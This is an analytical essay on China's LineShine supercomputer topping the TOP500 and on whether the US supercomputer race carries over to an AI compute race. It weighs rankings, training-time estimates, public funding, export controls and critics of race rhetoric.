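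That design is unusual for its processor, the LX2. Other exascale machines do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, but each of the LX2's 304 cores has its own matrix unit, which multiplies small blocks of numbers in a single step, and a vector unit for less regular work. Programs therefore do not have to copy data between a CPU and a separate GPU, though they do have to divide it between the LX2's fast and slow memory. A dedicated circuit moves data between the two memories while the cores calculate, and the compiler is designed to keep the most-used data in fast memory.

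Each node has two LX2s, and the listed core count corresponds to 22,680 nodes. Tom's Hardware gives 20,480, the number used in some of the large application runs. One of the runs Dongarra describes used 18,432 nodes to simulate a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the scale of a human brain. It sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about one percent of those nodes' peak.

Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* attributes the LX2 to Huawei, though the official entry lists no vendor. The chip was public before June 2026, because Guo and colleagues had described a 256-node pilot system with two LX2s in each node in a conference paper the previous November. China's submission surprised Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360. He told Reuters that he had expected a machine this fast but not that China would "want recognition for it".

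Observers have offered several reasons why China submitted LineShine to the ranking. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation sees an attempt to persuade the world that export controls are useless. Tom's Hardware points out that an all-Chinese machine leaves Washington with no Western parts to cut off, and cites reports that the developers used no public money, which would make disclosure less risky politically. The claim about money is hard to reconcile with the machine's location at a national supercomputing centre. The argument about parts is stronger, especially since the centre has been on the Entity List since 2021 and so had already received the main penalty for attracting attention. But that argument doesn't explain why China still has not submitted OceanLight, which also used a Chinese processor and came from a centre on the Entity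 List. One difference is that LineShine beat the best American machine by a fifth, while OceanLight's claimed score would have put it behind Frontier within about a year.

LineShine's listing shows that China could build and measure an exascale computer by 2026, but it does not confirm the claims about the older machines. LineShine has a different processor, comes from a different centre and arrived five years after the reported runs, so its listing provides little evidence about what happened in Wuxi in March 2021.

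China has also not resumed reporting as it did before 2019. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing from the November 2026 list, though it includes another new Chinese system, a cloud computer belonging to China Telecom. The Russian technology site ServerNews notes that this system uses Hygon processors, which had last appeared in a new entry in 2018, together with accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX.

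## From a supercomputer race to an AI compute race: the argument and its premises

China first led the TOP500 in November 2010, with Tianhe-1A. In his State of the Union address two months later, President Barack Obama mentioned that China had become home to the world's fastest computer. He spoke of "our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more research money. In an assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2012), an interagency group of American experts still called the United States the world leader, judging by the size and diversity of the country's computing staff and equipment.

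President Obama made exascale computing a national goal in July 2015. His executive order, *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (White House, 2015), cited "competition with other nations" but named no rival. It aimed to preserve American leadership, mainly to benefit the economy and science. Its first objective was an exascale computer about 100 times as fast on government applications as the 10-petaflop/s machines of the day.

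The tone changed after Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed chips, took first place in June 2016 with nearly three times the previous record score. That September, about 60 people, 40 of them from government agencies, met to discuss the implications. *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), from the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, reports their conclusions. The participants judged China a near peer, and many expected it to lead by 2020. They wrote that losing the lead would "severely compromise our national security" and asked for about a decade of much higher federal spending.

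The Department of Energy later made a similar case for AI. In May 2024 it announced the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) programme at the "AI Expo for National Competitiveness" (Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, 2024). Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said that FASST built on the department's role as the nation's "steward of advanced supercomputing" (DOE, 2024). Utility Dive reported that a bipartisan bill would have given the programme $2.4 billion a year for five years.

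President Donald Trump made the same link in his November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He declared a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and compared the effort needed to the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for science that included its laboratories' supercomputers, and to train large AI models on it.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, but it does not present this as a continuation of the exascale race. Its proposals concern private data centres, chips, electricity and exports.

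None of these documents sets out the whole argument step by step. Put together, it has four premises:

1. A country's place in the ranking measures its computing power.
2. Leading in computing power brings military and economic advantage.
3. Computing power for AI is the same kind of asset as a supercomputer.
4. The state should therefore pay for it, hurry, and keep it from rivals.

### Rank as a measure of national computing power

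The case for trusting the ranking is that every entrant runs the same test under the same rules on a complete, working machine. Chinese state media treat the ranking as a measure of national performance. According to People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026), LineShine's second win "further underscores the leading edge of Chinese supercomputing".

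But first place describes only one machine, and the participants in the 2016 meeting did not treat the ranking as proof that even that machine was useful. They dismissed earlier Chinese systems as unimpressive except on benchmarks. TaihuLight worried them because Chinese researchers were running real applications on it, and three of that year's six Gordon Bell Prize finalists were Chinese.

A bigger problem is that the ranking omits much of the world's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies have little reason to enter. Running HPL takes time on a machine that could be earning money, and publishing the result shows competitors how much capacity a company has. HPL scores are also a poor guide to speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have fairly similar HPL scores, but Eagle's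 peak 8-bit performance is nearly seven times as high.

Pilz and colleagues therefore made their own count. They searched the web for announcements of AI supercomputers, added TOP500 entries with many GPUs, and checked each system by hand. A system qualified if it had chips suited to AI training and at least 1 percent of the performance of the best AI system at the time. They found about 500 qualifying systems that had started up between 2019 and early 2025, and added up their theoretical peak speeds.

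Companies owned about 40 percent of this capacity in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. The United States had about 75 percent in March 2025 and China about 15 percent, while Germany and Japan, both prominent in the TOP500, had very little. The American lead over China was roughly five to one in 16-bit arithmetic, and nearly eight to one when the researchers used each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits.

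These shares are estimates from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. China's share also appeared to reach 40 percent in early 2022, and the researchers could not tell whether that was real. Even if the dataset missed half of China's capacity and none of America's, the United States would still have two and a half times as much as China.

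First place in the ranking, as with LineShine, is fair evidence that a country has the considerable engineering skill needed to build and run one enormous machine, but it reveals little about how much computing the country has. The ranking may also be capturing less of what is being built. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the record low number of new entries in November 2026 to AI data centres taking the new hardware.

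### What a lead is worth

The 2016 participants gave military and economic reasons for wanting to lead. Supercomputers are used to design nuclear weapons, ships, aircraft and missile defences. In the participants' experience, engineers had quickly used every increase in computing power. If China designed a weapon on better computers than the United States had, the United States might misjudge what the weapon could do. The participants also expected car makers, drug companies and oil firms to lose business to rivals with cheaper or faster computing. *The Vital Importance of High-Performance Computing to U.S. Competitiveness* (Ezell and Atkinson, 2016), written for a Washington think tank, made the economic case and called supercomputing a "game-changing technology".

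These reasons justify having very good computers, but not necessarily the best one. A laboratory that can run its simulation in a day does not lose much if a foreign laboratory can run the same one in 20 hours. China held first place from 2013 to 2017, yet the participants named no American weapon or product that had suffered as a result. They acknowledged that they could not quantify the likelihood of the harms they described. Many of them also worked for agencies that buy supercomputers or companies that sell them, and so stood to gain from the spending they recommended. Feldman (2017) titled his article on the report *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC*.

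A better argument in the same report concerns supply. The participants compared computing with shipbuilding. Commercial shipbuilding had left the United States, so the Navy had to support its own suppliers, who could not spread their costs over civilian customers. If the American computer industry shrank in the same way, the government would have to either pay far more for trusted machines or buy foreign ones it could not fully trust. This would matter even if the United States were never more than a few percent behind. The argument supports keeping the ability to design and make chips, which HPL does not measure. El Capitan ranked first on HPL with chips that came from Taiwan.

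### Whether AI compute is the same kind of asset

Until recently, the largest supercomputers for science were also the largest for AI. In Pilz and colleagues' reconstruction, Oak Ridge's Summit led the world in 16-bit speed in 2019 and 2020, China's OceanLight in 2021, and Frontier in 2022 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues hesitated to include OceanLight because its processors serve mainly as CPUs. Scientific and AI supercomputers still share many parts, such as GPUs, fast networks and liquid cooling. Tourassi, of Oak Ridge, argued in testimony to a House committee that research on supercomputers beyond exascale would make AI hardware more efficient and so help the United States compete with China.

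Company systems then pulled ahead of public ones. A Meta cluster led by June 2024, and by March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, compared with $600 million and 30 megawatts for El Capitan. El Capitan, the largest publicly owned system in the dataset, had 22 percent of Colossus's peak 16-bit performance. The performance of the best company systems had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and that of the best public ones 1.9-fold.

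Researchers have trained language models on the national machines, but on a much smaller scale than the companies. In 2024 a Japanese group that included RIKEN and Fujitsu released Fugaku-LLM, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained it on 380 billion tokens, or pieces of text, using 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 3 × 10²² operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is about 17,000 times as many.

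A Chinese team reported in 2022 that its BaGuaLu software could train a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on OceanLight at just over one exaflop/s in mixed precision. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take almost 16 years at that speed. Researchers at Oak Ridge tested training a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs in 2023 and reached 32 percent of the chips' peak speed. Both teams showed that the software worked at scale, but training a competitive model to completion would require much more.

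A simple calculation compares the machines more directly. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ operations by a machine's speed gives the training time. For El Capitan, using its HPL-MxP score as the speed, it is

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16.7 × 10¹⁸ per second) ≈ 3.0 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 346 days.

The speeds below for the two company systems are 40 percent of their 16-bit peaks, the share that Pilz and colleagues assume real training runs achieve. Pilz and colleagues projected the last row from past growth.

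| System | Assumed speed (exaflop/s) | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 7.92 | 731 days |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 508 days |
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 346 days |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 79 | 73 days |
| Leading company system, June 2026 (projected) | 200 | 29 days |

HPL-MxP is only a rough guide to training speed. It works well for El Capitan, whose score is about 38 percent of its 16-bit peak, close to the 40 percent assumed for the companies. Frontier's score is about 79 percent of its peak. If Frontier ran at the 32 percent that the Oak Ridge team measured, the job would take about three and a half years instead of 508 days. The estimate for LineShine could be off by a similar factor, and nobody has published a large language-model training run on it to check against. The calculation also assumes that a single user has each machine for the whole period, without breakdowns.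 El Capitan does classified weapons work, so no user would get it on those terms.

The example is also a year or more behind the largest training runs. Those grew about 4.2-fold a year up to 2024. If that continued, the equivalent run one year after Grok 4 would occupy El Capitan for about four years. A national exascale machine is therefore no substitute for a company cluster, and LineShine's first place is almost no evidence of how well China can train the most advanced models.

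Supporters of public AI computing can accept all this. FASST and the Genesis Mission are meant to produce models for science. These would be trained on data about materials, fusion or weapons that a company may have no commercial reason to use or no permission to see. Such models can be far smaller than Grok 4, and exascale machines are useful for this work. The Genesis order also covers cloud computing and partnerships with companies, so the government doesn't have to own every machine it uses. But producing models for science is a narrower goal than the "global technology dominance" that Trump's order begins with.

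### Public money and the case for hurrying

The scale of company spending also weakens the argument for state funding. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Amazon's cloud division planned to spend more than $100 billion. The $2.4 billion a year proposed for FASST is 3 percent of Microsoft's figure. If the aim is only to increase American AI compute, that much public money would add little to the total.

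Public machines can change who gets to use AI compute. University researchers can rent AI chips, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand at once, even briefly, can cost more than they can afford. These researchers have done much of the independent testing of companies' models. Public machines could serve them whether or not another country had a bigger one.

The argument for speed depends on a lost lead being hard to win back. The 2016 participants wrote that regaining it would be "extremely expensive". But first place on the TOP500 has moved between the United States, China and Japan eight times since 2010. The United States lost it in 2010, 2013, 2020 and 2026, and the first three times it spent large sums and recovered the lead within five years.

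Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in AI in which investment pays for larger systems, which produce better models, which attract customers and more investment. A supercomputer that simulates the climate, by contrast, does not bring in money for its successor. If the cycle is as strong as they suggest, an early lead in AI compute could grow, even though a lead on the TOP500 did not. That would be a reason to move quickly that does not depend on the history of supercomputing.

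### What LineShine says about export controls

The Action Plan argues that AI compute supports both the economy and new military capabilities, so denying it to adversaries is a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security" (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan calls for tracking where advanced chips end up and for new controls on the components of chipmaking equipment. It also promotes sales to allies, which the think tank CNAS (2025) describes as a marked change from the Biden administration's emphasis on restriction.

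The officials who raised the alarm about supercomputers in 2016 argued against controls on supercomputer components, writing that they hurt American sellers and "do little to retard the development of foreign competition". LineShine seems to support their view. Popa (2026), in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, stresses that the machine has no Nvidia, AMD or Intel processors. On this reading, the controls failed because American companies lost a customer and China gained a reason to develop replacement processors, which it then used to beat every American machine.

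The other reading is that the export controls worked, because LineShine has no advanced AI chips and trails El Capitan badly on HPL-MxP. Pilz and colleagues argue that China has to rely on inferior chips because it is cut off from the best American ones, and that it struggles to make its own because it cannot import the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They expected the United States to keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least six years.

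Each side is partly right, because the controls had more than one target. They failed to keep China from building a leading scientific supercomputer, though they may have delayed it, since the Shenzhen centre had planned its exascale machine for 2022. LineShine is poor evidence of whether the controls worked on AI chips, because a centre that mainly runs simulations might choose a CPU-only design even if it could buy GPUs, and Chinese AI companies do not train their models there. China's share of AI compute, estimated at 15 percent in 2025, is a better test. It suggests that the controls had some effect, though American companies' much larger spending would have produced a gap anyway.

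LineShine's significance may also depend on where its processors were made, which is undisclosed. If the factory used imported equipment, as most advanced chip factories do, China still depends on foreign tools even though it no longer depends on American chips. The Action Plan's proposed controls on chipmaking equipment would then matter more than those on finished chips.

### Critics of race rhetoric

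In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue against describing AI development as a race, because the language can do harm even if no race is under way. People who believe they are racing have a reason to skimp on safety and to treat cooperation as a concession. Their rivals hear the talk of a race and respond in kind, which can help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would rather present AI as a shared project with benefits for every country.

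The obvious reply is that the rivalry exists regardless of what people call it. The United States restricts China's access to chips, China kept its fastest machines out of the ranking for years, and both governments treat computing as a strategic resource. If one country changed its language or slowed down, it could not be sure that the other would follow.

The history of exascale supports the critics on one point. American sanctions probably contributed to China's decision to stop reporting its largest machines, which left the United States knowing less about Chinese computing than it had in 2016, when participants in the NSA and Energy Department meeting already feared misjudging China's strength. The supercomputer race offers little guidance on safety. Aurora arrived years late, but the delay was the only harm, and a rushed supercomputer would mostly have been unreliable. The critics worry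 about AI systems that work well enough to use before anyone has tested them properly, a risk the exascale race never posed.
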